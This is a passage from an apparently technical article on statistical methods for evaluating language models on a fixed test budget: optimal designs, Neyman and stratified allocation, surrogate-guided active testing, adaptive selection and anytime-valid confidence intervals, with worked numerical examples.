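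An optimal design need not use many distinct prompts. The matrix M is symmetric, so d(d + 1)/2 numbers determine it, and Huan and colleagues report that some optimal design always exists with at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct points. With 10 features, that is between 10 and 55 prompts, and the evaluator uses the rest of the 200 tests to rerun them. When an optimal design has exactly d points, each gets an equal share of the tests.

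### A worked example: one feature and a curve

Suppose an evaluator describes each prompt by a single number x, the sensitivity of its topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model might fail most on borderline requests, so the evaluator allows the failure rate to follow a curve:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x².

The feature map is φ(x) = (1, x, x²), and d is 3. Under D-optimality, one third of the tests go to each of x = −1, 0 and 1, as *An extended Generalised Variance, with Applications* (2014) states. For this suite,

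v(x) = 3 − 4.5x² + 4.5x⁴.

This equals 3 at the three tested points and is smaller everywhere between them, so by the theorem the suite is both D- and G-optimal.

For V-optimality, suppose that traffic is spread evenly from −1 to 1. If a share a of the tests goes to each end and 1 − 2a to the middle, the average of v(x) is

(8/15) × [1/(2a) + 1/(1 − 2a)].

This is smallest at a = 1/4. (In this example the A-optimal shares happen to be the same.)

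| Suite | Shares at −1, 0, 1 | Largest v(x) | Average v(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D- and G-optimal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 2.40 |
| V-optimal | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 4 | 2.13 |

Switching to the V-optimal suite lowers the average variance by 11 percent but raises the largest variance by a third. Predictions become more precise for x between about −0.66 and 0.66, which covers two thirds of the traffic, and less precise near the ends of the range.

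Neither suite includes any prompt with x = 0.5. If failures jump there, the fitted curve will miss the increase, and the calculated variances will be just as small. Pronzato warns that optimal designs tend to repeat observations at the same points, so they fail to reveal that the model is wrong.

### Finding the shares

With thousands of prompts and dozens of features there is no formula for the best shares, but a simple search finds them. Pronzato sets out the Fedorov–Wynn algorithm, which follows directly from the theorem:

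1. Start with any shares for which M has an inverse, such as equal shares for the whole pool.
2. Calculate v(x) for every prompt in the pool, and find the prompt x\* where it is largest.
3. If v(x\*) is within a small tolerance of d, stop.
4. Otherwise multiply every share by 1 − t, add t to the share of x\*, and return to step 2.

The prompt with the largest prediction variance is the right one to add because the determinant grows at the rate v(x) − d. Fedorov's version uses the step length that increases the determinant most,

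t = (v(x\*) − d) / (d(v(x\*) − 1)).

Wynn's version uses steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(k + 1) at step k, which amounts to adding one test at a time.

In the quadratic example, an evaluator might start from the V-optimal shares, where v is 4 at both ends. Fedorov's formula gives t = 1/9. Moving a ninth of the tests to x = 1 changes the shares to 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. The largest v(x) is now 4.5, at x = −1, because that end has lost tests. The next two steps lower it to 3.5 and then 3.21, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The determinant improves at every step, even though the largest variance rises at first.

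Each round takes roughly N × d multiplications, where N is the number of prompts and d is the number of features. For 10,000 prompts and 1,000 features, this is about ten million, far less arithmetic than a large language model uses to write one answer.

Fedorov's method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It can be slow because multiplying a share by 1 − t never reduces it to zero, so poorly chosen early points stay in the design. According to *An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers* (2023), Atwood proposed a much faster version in 1973 that also allows steps away from a badly chosen point. *Improvements on removing non-optimal support points in D-optimum design algorithms* (2007) gives a test for points that cannot belong to any D-optimal design, and dropping them during the search also saves time.

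Pronzato also describes a rule that updates all the shares at once by multiplying each aᵢ by v(xᵢ)/d. Prompts with above-average variance gain tests, and those with below-average variance lose them. In the quadratic example, the rule takes the V-optimal shares to one third each in a single step. A prompt with a share of zero stays at zero, so every prompt needs a positive share at the start.

The same search works for other criteria and for prompts that cost different amounts to run. *DAVED* (2024) uses Frank–Wolfe for V-optimal selection of data when each item has a price and the buyer has a fixed budget. An evaluator could do the same when some prompts start long agent tasks and others need only a one-line reply. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) uses the algorithm to choose comparisons for training a model of human preferences.

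#### From shares to whole prompts

The optimal design in the quadratic example puts a third of the tests at each of three points, but 200 tests can't be split evenly three ways. Rounding to 67, 67 and 66 raises the largest v(x) from 3 to 3.03. Kiefer and Wolfowitz show that the relative loss from rounding shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so rounding hardly matters when a few points share a large budget.

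Rounding is harder when the search spreads small shares over hundreds of prompts, or when the evaluator wants to run each prompt only once. With single runs, every aᵢ must be 0 or 1/n, so the problem becomes choosing the best subset, and the best subsets under the D and G criteria can differ. Evaluators commonly use an *exchange algorithm*, which starts with some suite and swaps a tested prompt for an untested one whenever the swap improves the criterion. The algorithm can stop at a suite that no single swap improves but that isn't the best, so evaluators usually run it from several starting points.

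### The four groups again

In the four-group example, the natural features are four indicators: φ(x) has a 1 in the position of the prompt's group and 0 elsewhere. Each coefficient is a group's failure rate. M is diagonal, its diagonal entries are the groups' shares of the tests, and the prediction variance for a group with n_g tests is σ²/n_g. If the evaluator draws the prompts at random within each group, the noise includes the differences between prompts in the same group as well as the randomness of the answers. We assume for now that the noise variance is the same in all four groups.

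If p_g is a group's share of traffic, the evaluator can choose among three targets:

- The variance of the overall failure rate is σ² Σ p_g²/n_g. It is smallest when n_g is proportional to p_g.
- The average prediction variance is σ² Σ p_g/n_g. It is smallest when n_g is proportional to √p_g.
- The largest prediction variance is σ² divided by the smallest n_g. It is smallest when all groups get the same number of tests.

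The table gives the resulting variances in units of σ²/200.

| Allocation | Tests in A, B, C, D | Overall rate | Average prediction | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (c-optimal) | 140, 40, 18, 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100 |
| Square root (V-optimal) | 99, 53, 36, 12 | 1.19 | 2.84 | 16.7 |
| Equal (G-optimal) | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2.15 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The equal allocation is also D-, A- and E-optimal here, and its largest normalised variance is 4, the number of features, as the theorem requires.

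Proportional allocation leaves two tests for group D, too few to learn much about the group with the worst failures. Equal allocation fixes this by giving group D a quarter of the tests, although it makes up only 1 percent of the traffic, and more than doubles the variance of the overall rate. The square-root allocation seems a good compromise for an evaluator with more than one goal. Compared with proportional allocation, it raises the variance of the overall rate by 19 percent and cuts the largest prediction variance to a sixth.

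Equal allocation can also give far too many tests to an outlier. If the pool contained one more prompt, so odd that it formed a fifth group of its own, a G-optimal suite would run that prompt 40 times. With embeddings as features, one garbled text far from all the others can likewise receive too many tests.

Proportional allocation is hard to improve on for estimating the overall rate, even with richer features. If the noise is constant and the model includes a constant term, no suite can estimate the average with a variance below σ²/n, and a suite whose features match the traffic reaches that minimum, including in the quadratic example. So an evaluator who wants only the average gains nothing from optimal design over a suite that matches deployment, unless the noise varies between prompts.

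In practice, the noise variance differs between prompts. A single 0-or-1 score has variance f(1 − f) for a failure rate f, which gives about 0.01 in group A and 0.24 in group D. An evaluator who knows the noise levels can divide each feature vector by the noise's standard deviation at that prompt, as *SPEED* (2023) does. The equivalence theorem then still applies, but the best allocation changes.

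### When the best suite depends on the answers

With 0-or-1 scores, the noise depends on the very failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. A straight line is also a poor model of a probability, because it can go below 0 or above 1. The usual alternative is *logistic regression*, in which the linear part predicts the log-odds of failure:

log[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = φ(x)ᵀβ.

One test at x now contributes f(x)(1 − f(x))φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ to the information matrix, so tests on prompts where the model almost never fails contribute very little. The best suite therefore depends on f, which the tests are meant to estimate.

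In a statistical model with one feature, x, where the log-odds of failure rise linearly with x, the D-optimal suite splits the tests equally between prompts that fail 17.6 percent of the time and prompts that fail 82.4 percent. The evaluator has to guess β to find these prompts. If the AI model is safer than the guess implied, and the chosen prompts really fail 2.8 and 38.8 percent of the time, 200 tests give about as much information as 111 tests at the optimal prompts. For an AI model that refuses nearly everything, the pool may contain no prompts with failure rates near 82 percent.

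When β is unknown, one option is a *locally optimal* design, which uses a single best guess of β. Huan and colleagues call this relatively crude because the result may depend sharply on the guess. For a new language model, the obvious guess is the previous model's behaviour, but misbehaviour rates can change a lot between models, as they did in the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues.

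A *Bayesian* design replaces the single guess with a probability distribution over β and optimises the criterion's average over that distribution. This makes the design less sensitive to a wrong guess, but the limit of d(d + 1)/2 distinct prompts no longer holds. Some statisticians call the method "pseudo-Bayesian" when the evaluator uses the distribution to choose the prompts but not to analyse the results. A *minimax* design optimises the criterion for the worst β in some range, and is usually the hardest to compute.

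In a *sequential* design, the evaluator tests a first batch of prompts, fits the model, and uses the fit to choose the next batch. This suits language models because running another batch takes only minutes. But if the early batches contain no failures, the fit provides little information about where failures occur, so the evaluator chooses the next batch with little more information than the first.

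#### Optimal labelling of preference data

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, apply A- and D-optimality to leaderboards that rank language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Human labels are expensive, so the problem is to decide which comparisons to pay for. Under the A-optimal rule, the goal is to minimise the sum of the variances of the models' scores. Each comparison gets a probability of labelling proportional to

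√(variance of its outcome, weighted by its influence on the scores / cost),

up to a maximum of 1. Comparisons on which people disagree get more labels, and expensive ones get fewer. The D-optimal version targets the joint uncertainty of all the scores. Its probabilities depend on the covariance matrix that they themselves produce, so the evaluator has to compute them by repeated approximation.

The rule needs an estimate of how often people will prefer each answer, which can come from old data or another language model acting as judge. A bad estimate makes the labelling less efficient but need not bias the ranking, because every comparison still has a known, non-zero chance of being randomly selected.

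Frauen and colleagues measured small gains from the A-optimal rule. In simulations with a budget of 2,000, it reduced the mean squared error of the scores by about 4 to 15 percent compared with random labelling, depending on the type of score. The confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped in all three cases. The data were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule would help on a real leaderboard.

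### Gaussian processes and effective dimension

An embedding of 1,000 numbers is too large for ordinary least squares with 200 tests. A Bayesian linear model gets around this by starting from a prior distribution for β, with covariance matrix Γ. After n tests, the covariance of β is

(σ²/n) · (M + (σ²/n)Γ⁻¹)⁻¹.

With the extra term, the inverse exists even when there are fewer tests than features. Huan and colleagues point out that this covariance does not depend on the scores when the noise is Gaussian with known variance, so the evaluator can still design the whole suite in advance. With 0-or-1 scores, this is only an approximation.

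A *Gaussian process* uses the same idea without an explicit list of coefficients. The evaluator chooses a function k(x, x′), the *kernel*, which gives the prior covariance between the failure rates of two prompts. It is typically high for prompts with similar embeddings. After a suite of n tests, the remaining variance at a prompt x is

k(x, x) − kₛ(x)ᵀ(Kₛ + σ²I)⁻¹kₛ(x),

where kₛ(x) lists the covariances between x and the tested prompts, Kₛ holds the covariances among the tested prompts, and I is the identity matrix. If k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀΓφ(x′), this is exactly the Bayesian linear model.

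If the prior variance is 1 at every prompt and the noise variance is 0.1, testing one prompt reduces the variance at another from 1 to 1 − ρ²/1.1, where ρ is the prior correlation between them. The variance falls to 0.26 for a close paraphrase with ρ = 0.9, but only to 0.92 for a loosely related prompt with ρ = 0.3.

A simple way to build a suite is to test the prompt with the largest remaining variance, update the variances, and repeat. Each choice reduces the entropy of the prior as much as any single test could, though the finished suite may not be the best of its size. The tests are placed differently from those in a classical linear design. Pronzato notes that with a parametric model such as the quadratic curve, the best observations concentrate on a few points, whereas precise nonparametric predictions require observations spread over the whole region. With a kernel that treats only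 close neighbours as similar, a test gives little information about distant prompts, so the evaluator has to place tests throughout the pool.

The number of features no longer measures the difficulty of the problem, since many of them may hardly matter. The *effective dimension* takes its place:

d_eff = Σ λⱼ / (λⱼ + σ²/n).

The λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel under P. Each one is the prior variance of the failure rate, averaged over P, along one independent direction of variation. A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension d_eff if its λⱼ is far above σ²/n, and almost 0 if its λⱼ is far below. If the suite mirrors deployment, so that M = H, the average remaining variance is (σ²/n) · d_eff. For the ordinary linear model, the same calculation gives σ²d/n.

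Suppose an embedding has 1,000 directions, of which ten have λ = 0.01 and the other 990 have λ = 0.000001. With 200 tests and σ² = 0.25, the effective dimension is 9.7, and testing reduces the typical uncertainty about a prompt's failure rate from 32 percentage points to 11. Least squares could not handle this problem, because there are fewer tests than directions. With 200,000 tests, the effective dimension would be about 450, because the noise would be low enough for the other 990 directions to matter.

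These figures depend on the λs, which are computed from the kernel, not from the graded answers. Suppose a small change in wording, such as adding a jailbreak phrase, raises the failure rate from 1 to 90 percent but barely changes the embedding. Once the evaluator has tested the original prompt, a smooth kernel will give the altered prompt a small variance, so the evaluator would be confident in a wrong estimate of its failure rate.

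## How does stratified sampling divide the budget, and when are its intervals valid?

A smooth kernel can make an evaluator confident in a wrong estimate because its predictions for untested prompts come entirely from a statistical model. Stratified sampling relies less on the features. The evaluator uses them only to form groups, or *strata*, and then draws prompts at random from each. If the groups are unrelated to how the AI model behaves, the estimate of the overall failure rate is less precise than it could have been, but it is still right on average.

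A valid interval around that estimate requires random selection, but its validity also depends on how the evaluator measured the noise in each group, whether they fixed the groups before grading began, and how they decided when to stop.

### The estimate and its error

Let p_g be group g's share of the pool, n_g the number of tests it gets, and s̄_g the average score of those tests. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

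Σ p_g s̄_g.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives the same number. Each of the N_g prompts in a group has inclusion probability n_g/N_g, so each score gets a weight of p_g/n_g.

The variance of the estimate is

Σ p_g² σ_g² / n_g,

where σ_g² is the variance of one score from a prompt drawn at random from group g. For 0-or-1 scores, σ_g² = f_g(1 − f_g), where f_g is the group's failure rate. This formula allows the same prompt to come up twice. If it can't, and each prompt has a fixed score, each term shrinks by the factor 1 − n_g/N_g. The total reduction is the same for every division of the budget, as the formulas that Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, set out make clear, so it has no effect on which division is best.

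In the four-group example, a simple random sample of 200 prompts estimates the true rate of 3.0 percent with a standard error of 1.21 percentage points. Dividing the prompts among the groups in proportion to their traffic lowers the standard error to 1.16 points. The improvement is small because proportional allocation removes only the chance variation in how many prompts come from each group, while most of the noise comes from which prompts fail within a group.

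### Neyman allocation

One more test in group g lowers the variance by

p_g² σ_g² / (n_g(n_g + 1)).

If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a test to the first group lowers the variance. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore about equal, which requires n_g to be proportional to p_g σ_g:

n_g = n · p_g σ_g / Σ p_k σ_k, with the sum over all groups k.

This is *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. A group gets more tests if it is larger or its scores are noisier. Morikawa and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the noise levels could find the best whole-number allocation by giving each test in turn to the group where it lowers the variance most. If each test in group g costs c_g, n_g should be proportional to p_g σ_g/√c_g. A group of agent tasks that cost 100 times as much to run therefore gets a tenth of the tests it would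 otherwise get.

The noise levels in groups A to D are σ_g = 0.10, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49. Neyman allocation gives them 96, 60, 37 and 7 tests, and the standard error falls to 1.03 points. A simple random sample would need about 276 tests to reach the same standard error.

Group D still gets only seven tests, which leaves a standard error of 18.5 points on its 40 percent failure rate. To give every group the same standard error, the evaluator has to keep σ_g²/n_g constant, so n_g must be proportional to σ_g². That gives about 5, 25, 46 and 124 tests.

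| Allocation | Tests in A, B, C, D | Standard error, overall | Standard error, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Varies | 1.21 | Varies |
| Proportional | 140, 40, 18, 2 | 1.16 | 34.6 |
| Neyman | 96, 60, 37, 7 | 1.03 | 18.5 |
| Equal tests | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1.23 | 6.9 |
| Equal errors | 5, 25, 46, 124 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

(Errors are in percentage points. Those in the last row are from before rounding to whole tests.)

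Choosing the number of tests so that every group's estimate has equal error makes the overall estimate much less precise. Group A makes up 70 percent of traffic but gets only five tests. There is a 95 percent chance that none of them fails, and a single failure raises the overall estimate by 14 points. Group D has only 100 prompts, so its 124 tests have to include repeats. When every group was equally noisy, giving each the same number of tests more than doubled the variance of the overall rate compared with proportional allocation. In this example it raises the variance by only 11 percent, because the small groups are the noisy ones.

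The allocation also depends on whether the evaluator wants equal errors in percentage points or relative to each group's rate. A standard error of 4.4 points is useful for group D but nearly useless for group A, where the rate is 1 percent. For equal relative errors, n_g must be proportional to (1 − f_g)/f_g, which gives about 154, 30, 14 and 2 tests. This is close to proportional allocation and leaves group D with almost no tests.

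### What the interval assumes

The usual 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 points either side under Neyman allocation. But the evaluator has to calculate the standard error from the same scores, and the result can be too small when failures are rare. There is a 38 percent chance that none of the 96 tests in group A fails. Group A then appears to have no noise, and the calculated standard error is 0.74 points instead of 1.03, even if the other groups' noise is estimated perfectly. The estimate itself also tends to be too low in these cases, which makes the narrow interval more likely to miss the true value.

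An interval from Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem because it doesn't use an estimate of the noise. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply it to stratified tests with 0-or-1 scores. For a chance δ of missing the true rate, the half-width is

√( ½ ln(2/δ) · Σ p_g²/n_g ).

The Hoeffding interval is valid at any sample size, but it is wide. With proportional allocation and δ = 0.05, its half-width in the four-group example is 9.6 points, so an estimate of 3 percent guarantees only that the rate is below 12.6 percent. Neyman allocation widens the half-width slightly, to 10.5 points. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible noise in every group, so moving tests away from groups with little noise does not narrow the interval. Choi and colleagues note that proportional allocation minimises this bound, while Neyman allocation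 minimises the variance.

Both intervals depend on the prompts being drawn at random. Without that, the graded answers only loosely bound the pool's failure rate. Suppose 6 of 200 tested prompts fail and each of the other 9,800 has a fixed but unknown result. The pool's failure rate could then be anything from 0.06 to 98.06 percent. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind to distinguish conclusions that are certain given the labels from those that are probable given the sampling.

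### Where the noise levels come from

Neyman allocation requires the σ_g, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing but can guess from something cheaper than a graded test.

Prompts can be grouped by the model's own stated confidence. Choi and colleagues did this with models' answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Most of the models were badly calibrated, and several were far too confident, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the confidence levels are used only to form groups. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54 percent of the questions correctly, the typical error with 200 graded answers was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation. It would have been about 2.8 with a simple random sample.

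Equal allocation did badly there, with an error of 4.56 points. GPT-5.5's answers were concentrated in a few confidence levels, so equal allocation used much of the budget on nearly empty groups. Unlike groups C and D in the worked example, those groups weren't noisy enough to justify that share.

Grouping by confidence requires the model's answer to every prompt in the pool, so it reduces how many answers must be graded but not how many prompts must be run. This is useful when experts do the grading, but it doesn't help an evaluator who can run only 200 long agent tasks.

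#### A smaller model as a guide

*Active testing* means choosing which items to grade so as to estimate a model's performance with fewer labels. The method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* requires the target model's answers only for the selected prompts. A smaller *surrogate* model takes the target's place in the planning:

1. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times.
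2. For each question, the evaluator groups the ten answers by meaning and calculates their *semantic entropy*. This is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more meanings.
3. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The others go into four strata of equal size, from low entropy to high.
4. In each stratum, the evaluator calculates the average share of answers that agree with the most common one. Treating this share, r, as if it were a success rate gives a guess at the noise, √(r(1 − r)).
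5. Each stratum gets tests in proportion to its size times this guess plus 0.75. The evaluator then draws questions at random within strata and grades the target's answers.

The added 0.75 keeps a stratum from getting too few tests just because the surrogate's predictions there are confident. It also keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional. The guess can't exceed 0.5, so the noisiest stratum gets at most 1.67 times as many tests per question as the least noisy.

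The experiments covered three text benchmarks and one with images, with pools of 198 to 12,032 questions. With 70 graded answers, the squared error was up to 28 percent lower than under simple random sampling. Matching the precision of random sampling took 22.9 percent fewer labels on average:

| Benchmark | Labels, random sampling | Labels, active testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
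| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

An "oracle" version, which used the target's true noise levels, shows how much better guesses could have helped. On MMLU-Redux, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800, the squared error was 91.4 percent of random sampling's with proportional allocation, 83.7 percent with the surrogate's guesses and 82.8 percent with the true noise levels. Results at individual budgets are less reliable than these averages. At 100 labels, the surrogate's measured error was five points lower than the oracle's, which is almost certainly just simulation noise because the oracle's allocation is the best possible for those strata.

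The surrogate captured nearly all of the gain available with five strata, but that gain was small. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, the evaluator needs 100,000 answers from the small model to save about 46 tests out of 200. This is worthwhile if each test takes an expert an hour, but not if a program grades the answers. The benchmarks also had answers that a program could match to a key. It is an open question whether a small model's uncertainty on exam questions has an equivalent for harmful requests, where the failure may be a confident and fluent answer.

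### Learning the noise from a pilot

Without a good surrogate, the evaluator can run a few tests in each group, estimate the noise, and use the estimates to allocate the remaining tests. This can go badly wrong when the pilot is small. With five pilot tests per group, there is a 95 percent chance that group A shows no failures and so appears to have no noise. Neyman allocation then gives it no further tests, so the evaluator estimates its failure rate from five answers, even though it makes up 70 percent of the traffic. Group A alone then contributes a standard error of 3.1 percentage points to the overall rate, three times the total standard error under the ideal allocation. A larger budget does not reduce group A's contribution, because all the additional tests go to the other groups.

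*TS-Neyman* is designed to prevent this. After the pilot, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each group's variance, wide for groups with few tests and narrower for groups with many. For each new test, the evaluator draws one plausible variance per group at random, calculates how much another test would help if those variances were true, and tests the group with the largest result. A group with no observed failures sometimes gets a high draw, so it keeps getting tests until the evidence that it is quiet is good. (Choosing by random draws from a posterior distribution is known as Thompson sampling, hence "TS".)

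Morikawa and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pool of 100,000 items, with budgets from 100 to 2,000. The pool had five groups, with error rates from 2 percent in the largest to 35 percent in the smallest. They also replayed the methods on CivilComments, a public set of online comments, scoring each comment by whether a fixed text classifier had mislabelled it. They ranked these comments by the classifier's confidence and divided them into five equal groups. The table gives the range of squared errors across budgets, as multiples of the error under ideal Neyman allocation.

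| Method | Simulated errors | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Largest estimated gain each time | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

On CivilComments, both methods that treated the pilot's estimates as exact did worse relative to the ideal allocation each time the budget increased. At 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the fifth of the data with the least confident classifications. TS-Neyman gave it 695, and always choosing the largest estimated gain gave it 1,506. Equal allocation, which needs no pilot, was never more than 21 percent worse than the ideal here. An evaluator with 200 tests and no reliable estimate of the noise could reasonably choose equal allocation.

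Morikawa and colleagues warn that minimising the error of an average can leave few tests for groups that are small or whose results vary little, even when those groups matter for safety or fairness. They recommend a minimum number of tests for each group.

#### The bias from reacting to scores

Using a group's scores to decide how many tests it gets can bias its average. Suppose an evaluator tests one prompt from a group with a 10 percent failure rate, tests a second only if the first fails, and reports the average failure rate. The reported rate is 0 nine times in ten and averages 55 percent otherwise, so its expected value is 5.5 percent instead of 10. It is too low because a first failure is averaged with a second test that usually passes, while a first pass is never followed by another test.

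For TS-Neyman, this bias disappears as the budget grows. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true rate and that its error approaches a normal distribution with the same variance as under ideal allocation. They assume a fixed number of groups, each with some noise, and their result is little help in judging a suite of 200.

The evaluator can also remove the bias exactly by estimating the overall rate once from the pilot and once from the later tests alone, with at least one new test in every group, then averaging the two estimates using weights chosen before testing. The pilot results can determine how many later tests a group gets but can't affect their scores, so both estimates and their weighted average are unbiased.

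### More prompts or more answers?

This remedy comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, who apply it to a different question: how many answers to collect for each prompt. A budget of T answers could go to T different prompts or to fewer prompts with K answers each. With Miller's formula for the variance of an average score, the second choice gives

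(K · Var[f(x)] + E[σ²(x)]) / T.

This rises with K. If the pool is large and a new prompt uses no more of the budget than another answer to an old one, the evaluator should never repeat a prompt when estimating the average.

New prompts often do cost more. An expert may have to write a marking scheme for each, for example. If preparing a prompt costs c_p and each graded answer costs c_a, the best number of answers per prompt is

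K = √( (c_p/c_a) · E[σ²(x)] / Var[f(x)] ).

When f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average answer variance is twice the variance of f. In that case, if preparing a prompt costs eight times as much as grading an answer, the evaluator should collect four answers per prompt.

Repeats are also the only option once every prompt in the pool is in the suite. How much they help depends on whether a prompt's result varies between runs. If each of group D's 100 prompts fails 40 percent of the time, the 24 repeats among its 124 tests are as informative as tests of new prompts would be. If 40 of the prompts always fail and the other 60 never do, testing each prompt once gives the group's exact failure rate, and the 24 repeats add no information.

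Shen and colleagues study fixed benchmarks of 19 to 100 problems, where the evaluator runs every problem many times. Each problem is its own stratum, with noise variance f(x)(1 − f(x)). A problem therefore needs more runs the closer the model's success rate on it is to one half, and few runs if the model always or never solves it. Their method gives each problem the same small number of pilot runs, pools the results in a Bayesian model to estimate each problem's noise, and divides the remaining runs by Neyman allocation. Pooling keeps the estimated noise above zero even for a problem the model solved in every pilot run.

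Tests of the method covered 107 benchmark-model pairs, using 1,024 recorded answers to each problem to establish the true success rates. Compared with equal repetition, the method lowered the variance by an average of 12.8 percent with 8 runs per problem and 33.6 percent with 64. An oracle given the true success rates would have lowered it by about 60 percent at either budget. In the active-testing experiment on MMLU-Redux, the oracle's advantage was only 17 percent, and the surrogate achieved nearly all of it. Fine strata offer much larger gains than coarse ones, but the evaluator has to estimate many more noise levels to get them.

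### Choosing prompts one at a time

The evaluator can also drop the strata and give each prompt its own chance of selection, updating the chances after every answer. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with an *augmented* inverse-probability estimator, which combines a prediction for every prompt with a correction from the tested ones. Let f̂(x) be the current prediction of f(x), and q(x) the chance that the next draw picks prompt x. If the draw picks prompt i and its score is sᵢ, that round's estimate is

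(1/N) Σ f̂(xⱼ) + (1/N) · (sᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) / q(xᵢ), with the sum over the whole pool.

The final estimate is the average over all n rounds. The first term is the failure rate that the predictions imply, and the second term corrects it. Each prompt's chance of selection cancels its weight, so the expected correction equals the average prediction error across the pool. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are, provided that every prompt has a positive chance of selection and that f̂ and q depend only on earlier rounds. If f̂ = 0 everywhere, this is ordinary inverse-probability weighting.

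Good predictions reduce the variance because only the prediction errors get weighted. If an evaluator in the four-group example knew the group failure rates, used them as predictions, and gave every prompt the same chance of selection, the standard error would be 1.16 points, the same as for proportional allocation. Wu and colleagues prove that with correct predictions, the best selection probabilities are proportional to √(f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x))). Using those here lowers the standard error to 1.03 points, the same as for Neyman allocation. The augmented estimator can therefore match the precision of stratification, and it can do better if the predictions distinguish between prompts in the same group.

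A prompt with a small q(x) can distort the estimate if it fails unexpectedly. If a prompt's chance of selection is a fiftieth of what it would be under uniform sampling, and it fails when its predicted failure probability was nearly zero, that one failure adds 25 percentage points to an estimate from 200 tests. This seems to be why LURE, an existing estimator that weights individual prompts, failed to beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, with either of two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty. The surrogate often had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the target, and the resulting weights dominated the estimate. In a stratum, by contrast, all prompts have the same weight, and the surrogate's mistakes about individual prompts average out.

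Wu and colleagues limit the damage by mixing in 5 percent uniform sampling, which gives every prompt a minimum chance of selection and caps its weight at 20 times its weight under uniform sampling. Their predictions come from the recorded results of thousands of earlier models, and their tests on benchmarks show large savings when such records exist. However, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops the same method further, reports from experiments on eight datasets that sophisticated adaptive methods do not necessarily outperform simpler ones, including uniform sampling.

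The intervals for this estimator are only approximate. Wu and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches the stated level as the number of tests grows. They also tried a standard inequality that holds at any sample size, but with 1,200 tests it gave a half-width of 1.57, which is wider than the quantity's full range of 0 to 1.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator who selects prompts one at a time will want to check the interval as it shrinks and stop when it is narrow enough, but ordinary intervals don't allow this. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance. Over hundreds of checks, the chance that it misses at least once is much higher, and an evaluator who stops when the interval is narrow is more likely to stop when the noise is underestimated. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference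 from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that most methods of active inference guarantee their intervals only at a fixed time or in the limit of large samples. An *anytime-valid* 95 percent interval has at most a 5 percent chance of ever missing the true rate, however often the evaluator checks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, combine early stopping with strata that the evaluator learns during the test. After each answer, the algorithm:

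1. divides the pool into groups, using a classifier that assigns each ungraded prompt to the group of the graded prompt with the most similar embedding;
2. calculates each group's average score and an error bound that depends on the variance of its graded scores;
3. stops if the combined bound is small enough;
4. otherwise draws the next prompt from the group where another test would reduce the bound most.

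The theorem behind Cer-Eval assumes a partition fixed in advance, in which each group has low variance and enough prompts. Under those conditions, the algorithm needs fewer tests than random sampling and its intervals hold at every step. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o on three benchmarks, Cer-Eval saved 20 to 40 percent of the tests, although less on AlpacaEval at some levels of precision. Every interval contained the benchmark average. But the experiments used partitions learned from the scores, which the theorem doesn't cover.

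#### Intervals from betting

*CELEUS* (2026) presents intervals that remain valid while the evaluator adapts the selection of prompts. Its estimate in each round resembles the augmented estimate, combining the true scores of prompts already graded, predictions for the rest, and a weighted correction from the newest prompt. Given everything seen so far, the expected value of this estimate is the pool's true failure rate.

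To turn these estimates into an interval, imagine a gambler for every possible failure rate v. Each gambler starts with one dollar and bets in each round that the estimates will differ from v on average. If v is the true rate, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching 40 dollars is then at most 1 in 40. The interval consists of all the values of v whose gamblers have never reached 40 dollars. It misses the pool's true rate at some point with probability at most 2.5 percent, whenever the evaluator stops. (The record of a gambler's fortune is called an *e-process*.)

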